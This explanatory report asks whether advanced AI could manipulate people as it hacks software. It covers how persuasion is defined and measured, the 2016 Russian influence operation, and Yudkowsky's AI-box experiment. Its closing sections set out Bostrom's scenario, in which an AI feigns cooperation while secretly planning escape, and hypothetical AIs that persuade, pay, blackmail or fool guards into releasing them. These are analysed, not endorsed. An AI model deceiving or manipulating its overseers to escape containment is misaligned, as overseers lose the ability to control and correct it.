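# Social hacking by AI: whether advanced AI could manipulate people as it can manipulate computer systems

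## What it means to hack a person, and how influence is measured

Social hacking means getting people to believe or do something by exploiting weaknesses in how they think, trust or feel, as a hacker exploits flaws in software. People did this to one another long before computers existed. The worry about AI is that a very capable system could do it far better than any person can, to one target or to millions at once.

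AI can already find and exploit flaws in software. In November 2026, *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, described a group of AI agents that searched the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. In one run, the agents confirmed 948 flaws that would let an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it, and wrote a repair for each. The run cost $1.2 million, or under $1,300 a flaw. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The question for this report is whether an AI could also search for inputs that manipulate a person, as it does for inputs that make a program misbehave.

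In *The Coming AI Hackers*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2021) predicts that "AI systems will be used to hack us." He defines a hack as a clever, unintended exploitation of a system that subverts its rules at somebody's expense, and he applies the word to tax codes and ice hockey as well as computers. The brain can also be hacked in this sense, because it evolved for life in small family groups and relies on mental shortcuts that other people can exploit. Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making* quotes the whistleblower Christopher Wylie, who says that hacking a mind means finding its cognitive biases and exploiting them. The idea has some laboratory support. CSIRO (2021), Australia's national science agency, reported three experiments in which a machine learned from people's moves in simple games how to steer their choices.

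### Which kinds of influence count

Suppose someone wants Maria to give money to a charity. They could go about it in several ways, only some of which are social hacking.

| Kind of influence | How it works | Example | Social hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Changes beliefs, attitudes or actions by communication, by fair means or foul | A volunteer shows Maria accurate figures on what a donation buys | Only if it exploits a weakness; this example does not |
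| Manipulation | Deceives her or bypasses her judgement | The volunteer makes her feel guilty about her holiday until she pays | Yes |
| Deception | Gives her a false belief | The volunteer invents a rich donor who will double her gift | Yes |
| Coercion | Attaches a penalty to refusing | The volunteer threatens to tell her employer a secret | Not by itself |
| Social engineering | Deceives her into giving away access, information or money | An email in the treasurer's name asks her to "confirm" her card number | Yes |

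These categories overlap. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats persuasion as the broadest category, manipulation as persuasion that undermines a person's ability to reason, and deception as a type of manipulation. Social engineering is the security industry's term for one practical use of deception. In Schneier's example, an attacker impersonates the chief executive in an email and asks someone in the finance department for a wire transfer. He regards this as a hack of trust and authority much more than of any computer.

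Coercion is hard to classify as hacking. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which sorts influence by how it acts on a decision, describes coercion as acting on incentives, through threats and the penalties behind them. A person who gives in to a credible threat may be reasoning well, in which case the threat has exploited her situation rather than her judgement. A bluff, however, works only if she believes something false.

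Philosophers have not found a definition of manipulation that fits every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups the attempts into three families, which define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and each has trouble with ordinary examples. If manipulation must be hidden, nagging and guilt trips don't count, because the victim usually notices them. Defining it as whatever bypasses reason is too broad, because, as *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out, people often take another person's word without conscious reasoning, and nobody calls that manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Researchers can still work with the clear cases, but two competent people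 can read the same chat transcript and disagree about whether the AI manipulated anyone, which limits how precisely anyone can count manipulation.

A government or company that uses such methods on a whole population, usually in secret, is running an influence operation. *The Emerging Risk of Virtual Societal Warfare* (Mazarr, Bauer and colleagues, 2019), a study for the RAND Corporation, discusses "hostile social manipulation" and gives Russia's efforts to influence elections as an example.

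### How far a mind resembles a program

An attacker who wants to break into a Linux server can install the same version of Linux at home and try ten thousand attacks on it first. Failed attempts have almost no consequences, and nobody hears about them. An attacker can't make an exact copy of a person to practice on, and the nearest substitute is a simulation. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay about AI and political power, concluded that an AI with a faithful enough simulation of someone could test many arguments on it and keep whichever worked best.

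*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested how faithfully language models simulate people changing their minds. The study asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each. Six models then simulated each participant, using that person's demographic details, personality scores and starting opinions. Five of the six showed no consistent bias in predicting people's final opinions. However, with all six models, the simulated participants changed their opinions more often than the real ones did, and by smaller amounts. All six also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. This last failure matters most here, because a persuader rehearsing on simulated people would want to learn which arguments convince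 real ones. When the researchers withheld the starting opinions, the simulations failed completely.

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) reports that language models give way to other people's opinions more easily than humans do, so an argument that works on a simulated target may fail on the real one. *DiPS* (2026) tested an agent designed to talk residents into evacuating, first on simulated residents and then on people playing the same characters. Overall success was similar, but for several characters the method that worked best in simulation was no longer the best when a person played the role. An attacker's rehearsal on simulated people therefore seems to predict average results fairly well but a particular person's response poorly. Better models may close this gap, although newer and more capable models did not always do better in Pohl and colleagues' tests.

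Computers and people also differ in how many targets a single exploit can reach. Machines that run the same version of a program share its flaws, so an exploit that works on one will work on many. People share some flaws too. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites some evidence that patients more readily choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. People also share weaknesses in perception. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, slight changes made to images to mislead neural networks also biased the choices of human viewers.

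But these shared weaknesses have only a small effect on what people choose. A kernel exploit gives an attacker control of the whole machine, whereas a well-chosen frame makes some patients somewhat more likely to say yes. People also respond very differently to the same argument. In the Reddit experiment, some participants ranked a comment as the most convincing of the three, while others ranked the same comment last.

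People also adapt to attacks faster than computer systems do. A server does nothing about an attack until someone notices and writes a patch, whereas people grow suspicious, ask a friend, or warn others while the attack is going on. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports that the main objection its writer heard from an opponent in debate was that societies, unlike operating systems, push back against new exploits. The writer answered that Lenin and Napoleon took power over societies that could push back. Another answer is that nobody can patch a brain, so human weaknesses take much longer to repair than software flaws. Once an engineer repairs a flaw in Linux, it is gone from every machine that installs the repair, while each new generation has to learn about confidence tricks afresh.

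Finally, a hacker knows at once whether an attack has worked, because the machine either grants access or refuses it, whereas a person who tells a persuader "I see your point" may be convinced or just polite. This difference matters for AI because developers improve a model by rewarding its successes, which they first have to detect. Some successes are easy to count, such as purchases, donations and surrendered passwords, and a company with millions of users could train a model on sales. One commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Three AI Pills* (2026) argued that developers cannot train for persuasion as they train for programming, because nobody can measure at scale how persuasive a reply was. That claim is too strong for actions that can be counted, but more plausible for beliefs, which nobody can observe directly.

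The analogy between hacking computers and manipulating people fits email scams well. A scammer can send one message to a million strangers, needs only a few of them to fall for it, and can tell it worked when the money arrives. The analogy is weakest when the aim is to change a particular sceptic's mind about politics in a way that lasts.

### Three claims that share one name

The claim that AI will be "superhuman" at persuasion can mean at least three things. An AI might persuade better than the average person. It might persuade better than the best people, such as champion debaters or gifted salespeople. Or it might be able to talk anyone into anything. *Superpersuasion* properly means persuading clearly better than the best people.

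People often cite evidence for one of these claims in support of another. In *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, a writer for the prediction-market site Manifold complained that beating "bored undergrads in a chat window" shows very little, just as beating people picked at random does not make a chess program superhuman. This is a fair objection to anyone who infers the second claim from the first, but it applies less to newer work that tests AI against experts. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, summarised one such study, from June 2026, as showing that AI reliably out-persuades experts.

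Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they refute the third claim and think they have also refuted the second. Mowshowitz describes the general error as noticing that an ability must have some upper bound and concluding that humans are already near it. The fact that some people will never change their minds, whatever anyone tells them, does not show that the best human persuaders have reached the limit with everybody else.

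Schneier worries about speed and scale, which none of the three claims captures. He does not think that being persuaded by an AI is fundamentally worse than being persuaded by a person, but he fears that confidence tricks, which once required a swindler to work on one victim at a time, will become as cheap as advertising. An AI with ordinary persuasive skill could do a lot of damage that way.

A second confusion is over which methods count as superpersuasion. One commenter on *The Three AI Pills* recalled being convinced for a year and a half that superpersuasion made no sense, until a friend explained that it included blackmail, bribery and deception. The commenter had been picturing "normal talking but magically I agree with the AI." Another commenter replied that they did mean talk alone, and that it would be enough. They argued that different cult leaders and salespeople win over different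 audiences, so an AI that combined all their skills could win over most people.

The Manifold writer ran into the same problem in practice. The writer opened a play-money market on whether its users could persuade the writer to settle it as "yes", promised to try hard to settle it as "no", and privately gave the users about a 20% chance. A month later the users had succeeded, helped by about $4,000 in donations to charity, some guilt, and one user's side-bet with his son. It is unclear whether this counts as persuasion. The writer asked whether, if someone gives an AI $10,000 to offer as a bribe, the result should be credited to the AI or to the money.

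Much of the disagreement about superpersuasion comes from people using the word differently. Two people can agree that an AI with a stolen secret could blackmail an engineer, and that no AI could talk a stranger into ruin in one short conversation, yet disagree about whether superpersuasion is possible because only one of them counts blackmail as persuasion. It helps to distinguish the means of influence. Lies belong with talk, since they work through what the listener believes. Bribes and blackmail depend on money or secrets that the AI must first obtain, and it could use them effectively even if it were a poor talker.

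### How researchers measure influence

To find out how much an AI persuades people, researchers need to know what those people would have thought without it. They cannot observe that for any individual, so they compare groups.

Suppose 2,000 people rate their support for a new road toll on a scale from 0 to 100. They are then split at random into two equal groups, and both groups' ratings average 48. One group talks for ten minutes with an AI that argues for the toll, and the other talks with the same AI about gardening. When everyone rates the toll again, the toll group averages 57 and the gardening group averages 50.

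The AI's persuasive effect is the difference between the groups, 57 − 50 = 7 points, which researchers usually report as seven percentage points. The full nine-point rise overstates the effect, since the gardening group rose by two points without hearing about tolls, perhaps because answering the question twice made them think. Random assignment makes this comparison fair. Had people chosen their own conversation, those already warming to the toll might have picked the one about tolls.

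Not every study uses a 0–100 scale, so researchers also divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 28, a seven-point effect is 7 ÷ 28 = 0.25 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a person from the middle of the gardening group to above about 60% of it. On a question where people's answers varied half as much, the same seven points would be 0.5 standard deviations, so one effect can be larger than another in points but smaller in standard deviations.

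Group size matters too. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone could plausibly shift this result by about 2.5 points either way. With 50 in each, it could shift the result by about 11 points, so a seven-point effect could be due to chance.

An average also doesn't show how many people moved, or how far. An average shift of seven points could mean that everyone shifted by seven, or that one person in ten shifted by seventy and the rest didn't move. The second result is arguably more alarming for someone worried about social hacking.

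Real experiments follow the same plan with variations. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100, then either discussed it with an AI model for at least five exchanges or turned over information cards, and then rated it again. They then took two tests of their behaviour, one of which involved money. The cards were as one-sided as the AI, so the difference between the groups shows what conversation adds to reading. The same AI would probably have looked stronger against a group that read nothing on the topic. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), human persuaders earned a dollar for every twenty percentage points they moved their partner, up to five dollars. Paying them gives them a reason to try, which is important for comparing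 them with an AI.

When an experiment compares an AI with human persuaders, the choice of persuaders determines which claim it can test. A comparison with ordinary participants can show only whether the AI is more persuasive than the average person, so a test of superpersuasion needs the best persuaders the researchers can recruit. No experiment could establish that an AI's ability to persuade has no limit, and a present-day model's failure to persuade someone does not settle what a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability in nearly all fields, could do.

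The size of an effect also doesn't show how the AI achieved it. A seven-point shift could come from accurate facts or from lies, which is why Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics separately from changes of belief. Outside the laboratory, even the size of an effect is hard to measure. Nobody randomly assigned American voters to see Russian posts in 2016, so researchers studying the effects of those posts have to find a comparison group after the fact.

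## The Russian influence operation in the 2016 US election

Russia interfered in the 2016 US presidential election in two main ways. Employees of the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg, posed as Americans on social media. Separately, Russian military intelligence stole and published emails and documents from Hillary Clinton's campaign and the Democratic Party.

Two official reports describe the operation in detail. Special counsel Robert Mueller's *Report On The Investigation Into Russian Interference In The 2016 Presidential Election* (2019) draws on nearly 500 search warrants and interviews with about 500 witnesses. In October 2019, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee released the social media volume of *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*. It relies heavily on data that social media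 companies provided, and the committee warns that the full extent of the activity remains unknown.

### How the Internet Research Agency worked

Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to Vladimir Putin, paid for the IRA, and the Senate committee concluded that it acted at the Kremlin's direction. The IRA was part of a wider project that cost about $1.25 million a month, some of which went on propaganda aimed at Russians. By July 2016 more than eighty employees worked in the IRA's US department. One former employee, who wrote for a different department, described a quota of five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments per shift.

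The IRA began by studying its targets. In June 2014 two employees got American visas by lying about the purpose of their trip, then visited nine states to collect information and photographs. Others read tens of thousands of comments by American internet users to learn what they argued about and how. One operative, posing as an American, asked a grassroots group in Texas for advice and learned that campaigners should concentrate on "purple states like Colorado, Virginia & Florida".

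Staff then began running accounts in the names of invented Americans. By early 2015 they were also building large groups around divisive issues. According to Mueller, the Facebook group "United Muslims of America" had over 300,000 followers when Facebook shut it down. "Don't Shoot Us", which posed as a campaign against police violence, had over 250,000, and "Being Patriotic" had over 200,000. The IRA ran groups on opposite sides of the same arguments.

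Most of what these groups posted had nothing to do with the election. Only about 7% of the IRA's Facebook posts and 6% of its tweets named Clinton or Donald Trump. The Senate committee thinks the harmless posts served to win people's trust, so that an occasional political message would reach a friendly audience. Its example is a page called "Army of Jesus", which had over 216,000 followers. In late October 2016 the IRA posted several ordinary religious messages there. On 1 November it claimed on the page that Clinton had approved the removal of God from the Pledge of Allegiance, and the next day it resumed posting religious messages.

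The IRA also bought advertisements, many of which invited people to follow its pages. About a quarter of the advertisements reached nobody. Staff chose audiences crudely, by place and broad interest, and never used the Facebook tool that lets an advertiser upload a list of particular people. This was far from personalisation, which means fitting a message to what is known about the person who receives it.

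On Twitter, IRA employees ran accounts such as @jenn_abrams, supposedly a Trump supporter from Virginia, who had 70,000 followers. Another, @TEN_GOP, posed as the voice of Tennessee Republicans. Managers told staff to cultivate influential people, and to count it as a success if one of them merely shared a post. This often worked. Donald Trump Jr. and the campaign adviser Kellyanne Conway both retweeted @TEN_GOP, and American news outlets quoted IRA accounts as though they were ordinary citizens. The IRA also ran a network of automated accounts, or bots, which reposted messages and pushed chosen hashtags up Twitter's rankings.

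Employees recorded how many people saw, liked and shared each Facebook post, and managers presented the figures at meetings with Prigozhin. These figures gave the IRA some of the quick feedback that a computer hacker gets, but they measured only attention, not whether a post had changed anyone's mind.

### Getting Americans onto the street

The IRA could check its results more easily when it asked people to do something. It organised dozens of rallies inside the United States. According to Mueller, an IRA persona usually announced an event and sent private messages asking its followers to come. The operative then asked one of those who showed interest to act as coordinator, claiming to be out of town or busy that day. The operative told journalists about the rally and referred them to the coordinator, who was a real American and believed in the cause. Afterwards the IRA posted photographs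 of the rally.

In May 2016 the IRA used this approach to organise two opposing events in Houston. It called a protest against Islam outside an Islamic centre through its "Heart of Texas" page, and a rally in support of the centre at the same time and place through "United Muslims of America". Neither set of advertisements mentioned the other event. People came to both and shouted at each other across the street. The Senate Intelligence Committee puts the cost of promoting the two events at $200.

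The IRA also paid a Florida woman over $1,000 to attend two rallies dressed as Clinton in a prison uniform. In May 2016, a few days before Prigozhin turned 55, its employees persuaded an American to stand in front of the White House with a sign wishing a happy 55th birthday to "Dear Boss".

These successes are easy to overstate. Facebook found 130 events that IRA pages had promoted, and about 62,500 users said they would attend one, but saying so took only a click, so far fewer may have gone. Attendance at the rallies ranged from hardly anyone to hundreds of people. Mueller found no evidence that any American knowingly helped the IRA.

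### What the large numbers count

People often quote figures about the operation without explaining them, and the figures measure quite different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| 470 Facebook accounts, about 80,000 posts | Accounts that Facebook traced to the IRA, and their posts from January 2015 to August 2017 | The period runs nine months past the election. The Senate committee's own data contain about 61,500 posts |
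| 29 million people | Users whose news feeds directly received an IRA post | Many may have scrolled past it |
| Up to 126 million people | The same group plus those who may have received a post because somebody else shared, liked or followed it | This is Facebook's estimate of possible reach over two years |
| Over 3,500 advertisements, about $100,000 | What the IRA bought from Facebook, according to Mueller | The Senate committee counts 3,393 advertisements, which 11.4 million people saw |
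| 3,814 Twitter accounts | Accounts that Twitter linked to the IRA | They sent about 176,000 tweets in the ten weeks before the election, and 8.4% of those concerned the election |
| 50,258 automated Twitter accounts | Bots that Twitter linked to Russia | Twitter could not firmly connect them to the IRA, so they do not belong in the IRA's total |

The most famous figure, 126 million people, is more than a third of the US population, but it includes anyone who had even one IRA post in their feed over two years. Facebook estimated in 2017 that about one in every 23,000 items in users' news feeds came from the IRA. At that rate, someone who scrolled past 200 items a day would see an IRA post about once every four months.

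The IRA's $100,000 of advertising equaled less than 0.01% of the $1.4 billion spent on digital political advertising in the 2016 election cycle. Its advertisements also got 56% of their views after election day, too late to affect the vote. Of the 1,519 advertisements that people saw before the election, only 77 mentioned Clinton or Trump.

However, the Senate Intelligence Committee argues that advertisements are the wrong thing to measure because they were a minor part of the operation. The IRA's free posts reached far more people. Users liked, shared or commented on IRA posts about 76 million times on Facebook and 187 million times on Instagram, which got much less press attention.

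National averages can also hide heavy exposure in particular groups. The committee found that the IRA targeted Black Americans more than anyone else. Over two thirds of its Facebook advertisements contained a term related to race, and five of its ten most popular Instagram accounts addressed Black audiences. Some of this material urged people not to vote, or to vote for the Green candidate Jill Stein. The figure of one IRA post per 23,000 is an average over everybody on Facebook, so we can infer little from it about what a follower of "Blacktivist" saw.

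### The theft and release of Democratic emails

While the IRA was posting, officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, broke into Democratic computers, largely by deceiving people. In March 2016 they began sending spearphishing emails to Clinton's staff and volunteers. Such emails, a standard form of social engineering, seem to come from somebody the target trusts and trick the target into giving up a password or installing malicious software. The victims included John Podesta, the chairman of Clinton's campaign.

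In April the GRU tricked an employee of the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, which works to elect Democrats to the House of Representatives, into giving up their login details. By 12 April its officers had used those details to enter the committee's network. They stole more passwords, including those of administrators with unrestricted access, and took over about 29 computers. Six days after first getting in, they used the network's connection to the Democratic National Committee, which runs the national party, to compromise more than 30 computers there, including the mail server. The GRU's software recorded what employees typed, took screenshots and sent files out through an encrypted channel.

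According to Mueller, the GRU began posting the stolen documents in June 2016 on a website called DCLeaks. On 14 June the Democratic National Committee announced that Russian hackers had broken in, and the next day a blogger calling himself Guccifer 2.0 claimed that he was Romanian and had done it alone. GRU officers had invented him, and hours before his first post they had searched for English phrases that then appeared in it, such as "some hundred sheets" and "worldwide known". They also used their invented identities to offer journalists early access to unpublished files.

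The GRU passed many of the documents to WikiLeaks, which published thousands of them on 22 July. WikiLeaks started releasing Podesta's emails on 7 October, less than an hour after the media published a video of Trump talking about women in graphic terms.

This operation combined technical hacking with social hacking. By deceiving one employee, the GRU gained entry to a network and took material from it to influence millions of voters. The second stage differed from the IRA's work because the documents came from real Democratic accounts, although the GRU lied about who was releasing them and why. A voter who turned against Clinton after reading a genuine email had learned something true, even if a foreign government had chosen what she would learn and when.

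### Whether the operation changed minds or votes

The figures for posts, followers and rallies cover what Russia did and how many people it may have reached, but not what difference it made. Clint Watts, a former FBI agent, told the Senate committee in March 2017 that Russia had run the most effective influence campaign in history. Eugene Rumer, formerly the US intelligence community's senior analyst on Russia, said the Kremlin would probably see a major success whether or not it had set out to help Trump, because the affair had distracted the United States and damaged its standing. He may well be right, but his claim is about political disruption, which could have happened even if no voter changed sides.

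The IRA's staff thought they had affected the election result. The committee obtained one employee's account of the morning after the election, in which colleagues opened a small bottle of champagne to celebrate the result of their work. This is weak evidence of their influence, since they could not know any better than anyone else why Trump had won.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) looked for an effect of the Russian campaign on individual voters in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. The polling firm YouGov surveyed the same people in April 2016, in October 2016 and shortly after the election. According to New York University's press release, *Exposure to Russian Twitter campaigns in 2016 presidential race* (2023), the respondents roughly matched the US voting-age public in their demographics. The researchers linked the answers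 of 1,496 respondents to their Twitter feeds, so they could see which IRA posts had appeared in each person's feed and how that person's views had changed.

Exposure to Russian posts was extremely uneven, with 1% of the respondents accounting for 70% of it and 10% accounting for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, but the median respondent's contained none. By comparison, the average feed contained 106 posts a day from national news media and 35 from American politicians.

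Russian posts mostly reached people whom a campaign would not need to win over. Respondents who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many of these posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. Few respondents had sought out Russian accounts. By election day, 75–80% of the exposure came from retweets, typically by ordinary users they already followed.

Eady and colleagues then compared changes in opinion among people with more and less exposure. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on issues, political polarisation or how they voted. This fits earlier research, which has mostly found that election campaigns change few votes.

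Bail and colleagues (2020) had already reported a similar result for a later period. They surveyed Twitter users in the autumn of 2017 and tracked who interacted with IRA accounts, before the public knew which accounts those were. They found no substantial effect on six political attitudes and behaviours, and suggested that the IRA had mainly reached people who were already polarised. The study is weaker evidence about the election than Eady and colleagues' because it began about a year after the vote, covered only one month, and took place after Twitter had removed many of the Russian accounts.

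The same article mentions some evidence in the other direction, a working paper which found that people whom IRA bots had contacted changed how often they tweeted and the tone of their tweets. But the paper describes this finding as correlational, and a change in tone does not show that anyone changed their vote.

### What the Twitter studies cannot show

Both main studies cover only Twitter. This is a serious gap because much of the IRA's effort to discourage Black voters took place on its Facebook and Instagram pages. Results from a Twitter audience made up largely of strong Republicans are a poor guide to how IRA pages like "Blacktivist" affected their followers.

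They also do not measure the effect of the stolen emails. Those emails reached the public through newspapers and television as well as social media, so people who saw no IRA tweets could still have heard about them. The same problem affects IRA tweets that journalists quoted. If a false story spreads from Twitter to the evening news, it can influence people in the comparison group too, so comparing the two groups will understate its effect.

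The studies could also miss an effect large enough to matter in a close election. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency, by fewer than 80,000 votes out of nearly 14 million. If about three voters in every thousand in those states had switched from Trump to Clinton, she would have won. In a survey of 1,496 people, chance alone can shift a simple percentage by about 2.5 points either way, roughly eight times as much. Uneven exposure makes this worse: 1% of the sample is only about 15 people, so any estimate of how heavy exposure affects a voter rests on very few cases.

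Users were not randomly assigned to see IRA posts. Researchers can adjust for differences such as age and party, but the heavily exposed users may also have differed from everyone else in ways the survey did not record. Few undecided voters had a feed full of IRA posts, so the results don't show how undecided voters would have reacted to one.

The sceptics have a stronger case about the tweets than about the operation as a whole. IRA tweets are unlikely to have changed many votes, because they mostly reached committed Republicans and made up a tiny part of what people read. These studies don't answer whether the emails or the Facebook pages tipped a very close election. The campaign could also have had effects other than changing votes. The research centre that published the study by Eady and colleagues notes that the campaign "may still have had consequences", even though the study found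 no change in attitudes or voting.

### The lessons each side draws

People who doubt that AI could manipulate whole populations can point to 2016 as evidence that reaching people does not mean influencing them. Russia spent years on the operation and put its posts in front of tens of millions of people, but the best available data on individual voters show no effect. Cheaper or better-written posts would not obviously have helped, because the IRA's main difficulty on Twitter was that the wrong people saw them. An AI that produced a thousand times as many posts would still have to compete with the news and politicians for the attention of undecided voters.

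Those who worry about AI can reply that the IRA was not very good at persuasion. Its employees wrote to a quota, in a foreign language, for broad categories of people. They could not hold a long private conversation with each of a million voters. Their failure to change minds on Twitter is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI system that could hold such conversations would succeed.

Both arguments are reasonable, but they concern the part of the operation that broadcast messages to crowds. The clearest successes came when a Russian operative wrote to one person and asked for one thing, such as a password or an afternoon spent running a rally. These were also the cases where the operative could tell whether the attempt had worked. Even so, the IRA did not have to change the minds of the people who ran its rallies for Trump, because it sought out people who already supported him.

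## The case that people can be hacked

The claim that AI could hack people has a strong version and a modest one. The strong version is that a superintelligence could talk almost anyone into almost anything. The modest version, which could be true even if the strong one is false, is that an AI could gain a dangerous amount of influence with only a small edge over human persuaders, or just a reputation for good advice.

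### The AI-box experiment

The best-known argument for the strong version is about containment. If a very intelligent AI might be dangerous, its makers could seal it inside a computer whose only link to the world is a text channel to its programmers, and release it once they were convinced it was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, answered in 2002 that the AI would persuade them to let it out. He argued that securing the computer wouldn't help, because "humans are not secure." When people told him they could always say no, whatever the AI said, he offered to test this.

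In Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, one person plays an AI and another plays a gatekeeper with the power to release it. They talk in a private text chat for at least two hours, and the AI player pays a small sum if the gatekeeper doesn't release the AI. Yudkowsky, playing the AI, persuaded Nathan Russell to let him out in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean that July, with $20 at stake.

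Those two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky then wrote a fuller set for anyone who wanted to play again:

- The AI player may promise or threaten anything within the story, but may not offer the gatekeeper real money or make real threats.
- The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking someone into typing the words doesn't count.
- The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but may argue illogically, drop out of character or simply refuse to be convinced.
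- The AI player decides how any test within the story turns out. A gatekeeper who demands a cure for cancer has to accept that the AI has produced one, but can still refuse to release it.
- The gatekeeper decides alone and may not consult friends. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the story skips ahead a week.
- Neither player reveals anything except the result, unless both agree to.

Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because people who read how a gatekeeper lost would tell themselves they would never have fallen for it. He has said only that he used no clever trick and did not bribe anyone.

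In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), he reported three more games. People had started offering him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into releasing him, and he was tempted by the money. He won the first and lost the next two, which left him with three wins and two losses overall. He then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

Other volunteers have played since, with mixed results. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game in which the gatekeeper gave in. *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* describes one in which the AI player failed to get out, and reports that the gatekeeper found the game uninteresting.

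### What secret games can show

The games do show that some people who felt certain no words could make them open the box were wrong about themselves. A human persuaded them in only a couple of hours of typing. A real AI might be far more capable than Yudkowsky, and its guards would have to hold out for years.

The games are much weaker evidence of how often such persuasion works. Three wins in five would fit a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95% even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, and they were not. Yudkowsky's early policy was to play only against people who supported boxing and who said they couldn't imagine an AI persuading them. The players in the three later games seemed to him more curious than convinced that an AI couldn't persuade them, and they had more money at stake. Either difference, or chance, might explain his two losses. Yudkowsky calls his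 results "strictly anecdotal evidence." Nobody knows how many games between other volunteers went unreported.

Because the methods are secret, outsiders also can't judge whether they would work elsewhere. A gatekeeper who gives in during a game loses only money and harms nobody, so arguments that succeed there might fail with a guard who believed lives depended on the decision. The rules also remove some of a real guard's best defences. One commenter on the frustrated AI player's account said he would respond to a real AI by thinking overnight and asking other smart people. But the rules handicap the AI as well. A real one could win by trickery or by persuading a night janitor with a phone, both of which Yudkowsky excluded.

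The chance of escape also depends on how many guards there are and how many must agree to release the AI. Suppose an AI talks to ten guards, each with a 20% chance of giving in, and that their decisions are independent. If any one of them can release it, the chance that it gets out is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If all ten have to agree, the chance is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Real guards' decisions would not be independent, since one argument might work on several of them and they could warn each other. Still, the release rule could let out an AI that usually fails to persuade a guard, or contain one that usually succeeds.

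Yudkowsky also has an argument that doesn't rely on the games. He says that when people can't think of anything that would convince them, their brains have searched for an answer and not found one yet, which doesn't show that none exists. He is right, but his argument doesn't show that something would convince them.

An amateur chess player facing a champion can't predict which moves will beat him, but he can predict that he will lose. However, even a perfect player can't win from a hopeless position, and even a perfect persuader can't succeed if no words would work. The strong version depends most on the premise that for almost anybody, however determined, and almost any request, some sequence of words would work. Three wins over volunteers, in a game with no lives at stake, offer only slight support for a claim that broad.

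### Bostrom's account of how an AI gains power

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter. They are improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking computers, inventing technology and making money. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so an AI that could out-argue any living person might still not qualify.

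Bostrom's story has four phases. First, researchers build an AI that can help improve itself. Second, the AI becomes the main source of its own improvement, and its intelligence rises very quickly. Third, it prepares in secret, pretending to cooperate while it works out a plan and escapes human control. Fourth, it carries out the plan openly.

Manipulation is most useful to the AI during the secret phase. If its makers have kept it on an isolated computer, it could persuade them to connect it to the internet. It could also recruit people to do physical work for it and persuade companies and governments to adopt policies that suit it.

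This account depends less on extraordinary persuasion than it first appears, for two reasons. First, the superpowers can substitute for one another. An AI that couldn't talk its way out could try to hack its way out, and one with no social skills but great ability in AI research could build the social skills it lacked. Second, the plan can require little persuasion. Bostrom thinks one compliant human helper would probably be enough to get the AI through the secret phase. In one scenario he borrows from Yudkowsky, the AI needs somebody it can pay, blackmail or fool into following simple instructions, and Bostrom remarks that people with ordinary skills find such victims every day.

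Bostrom's account depends most on the premise that much greater intelligence brings much greater power. He argues from the history of our species that minds slightly better than other animals' gave humans control of the planet, and that minds far better than ours should bring far more power. In an objection quoted in the reading-group guide, the computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without any such gain in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to relate to us as a human does to a mouse, but Davis asks why the relationship could not be more like that of an elephant to a mouse. An elephant's bigger brain does not by itself give it control over what the mouse does.

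### Why an AI might out-persuade everyone

To get from "very intelligent" to "very persuasive", people who hold the strong version usually rely on further arguments. One is about combining human skills. Scott Alexander, one of the writers of a 2025 forecasting scenario called AI 2027, sets it out in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Persuasion is an ordinary skill, which some people have to an exceptional degree.
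2. A superintelligence could learn any skill that people can learn.
3. Exceptional persuaders have different skills, and one system could have them all.
4. Therefore a superintelligence could persuade better than any single person.

His examples include Bill Clinton's charm, Otto von Bismarck's statecraft, Steve Jobs's power to inspire and Taylor Swift's popularity. He finds it odd to expect that an AI could invent starships but would be helpless in conversation. He asks readers to imagine the AI as an extremely attractive person on a video call.

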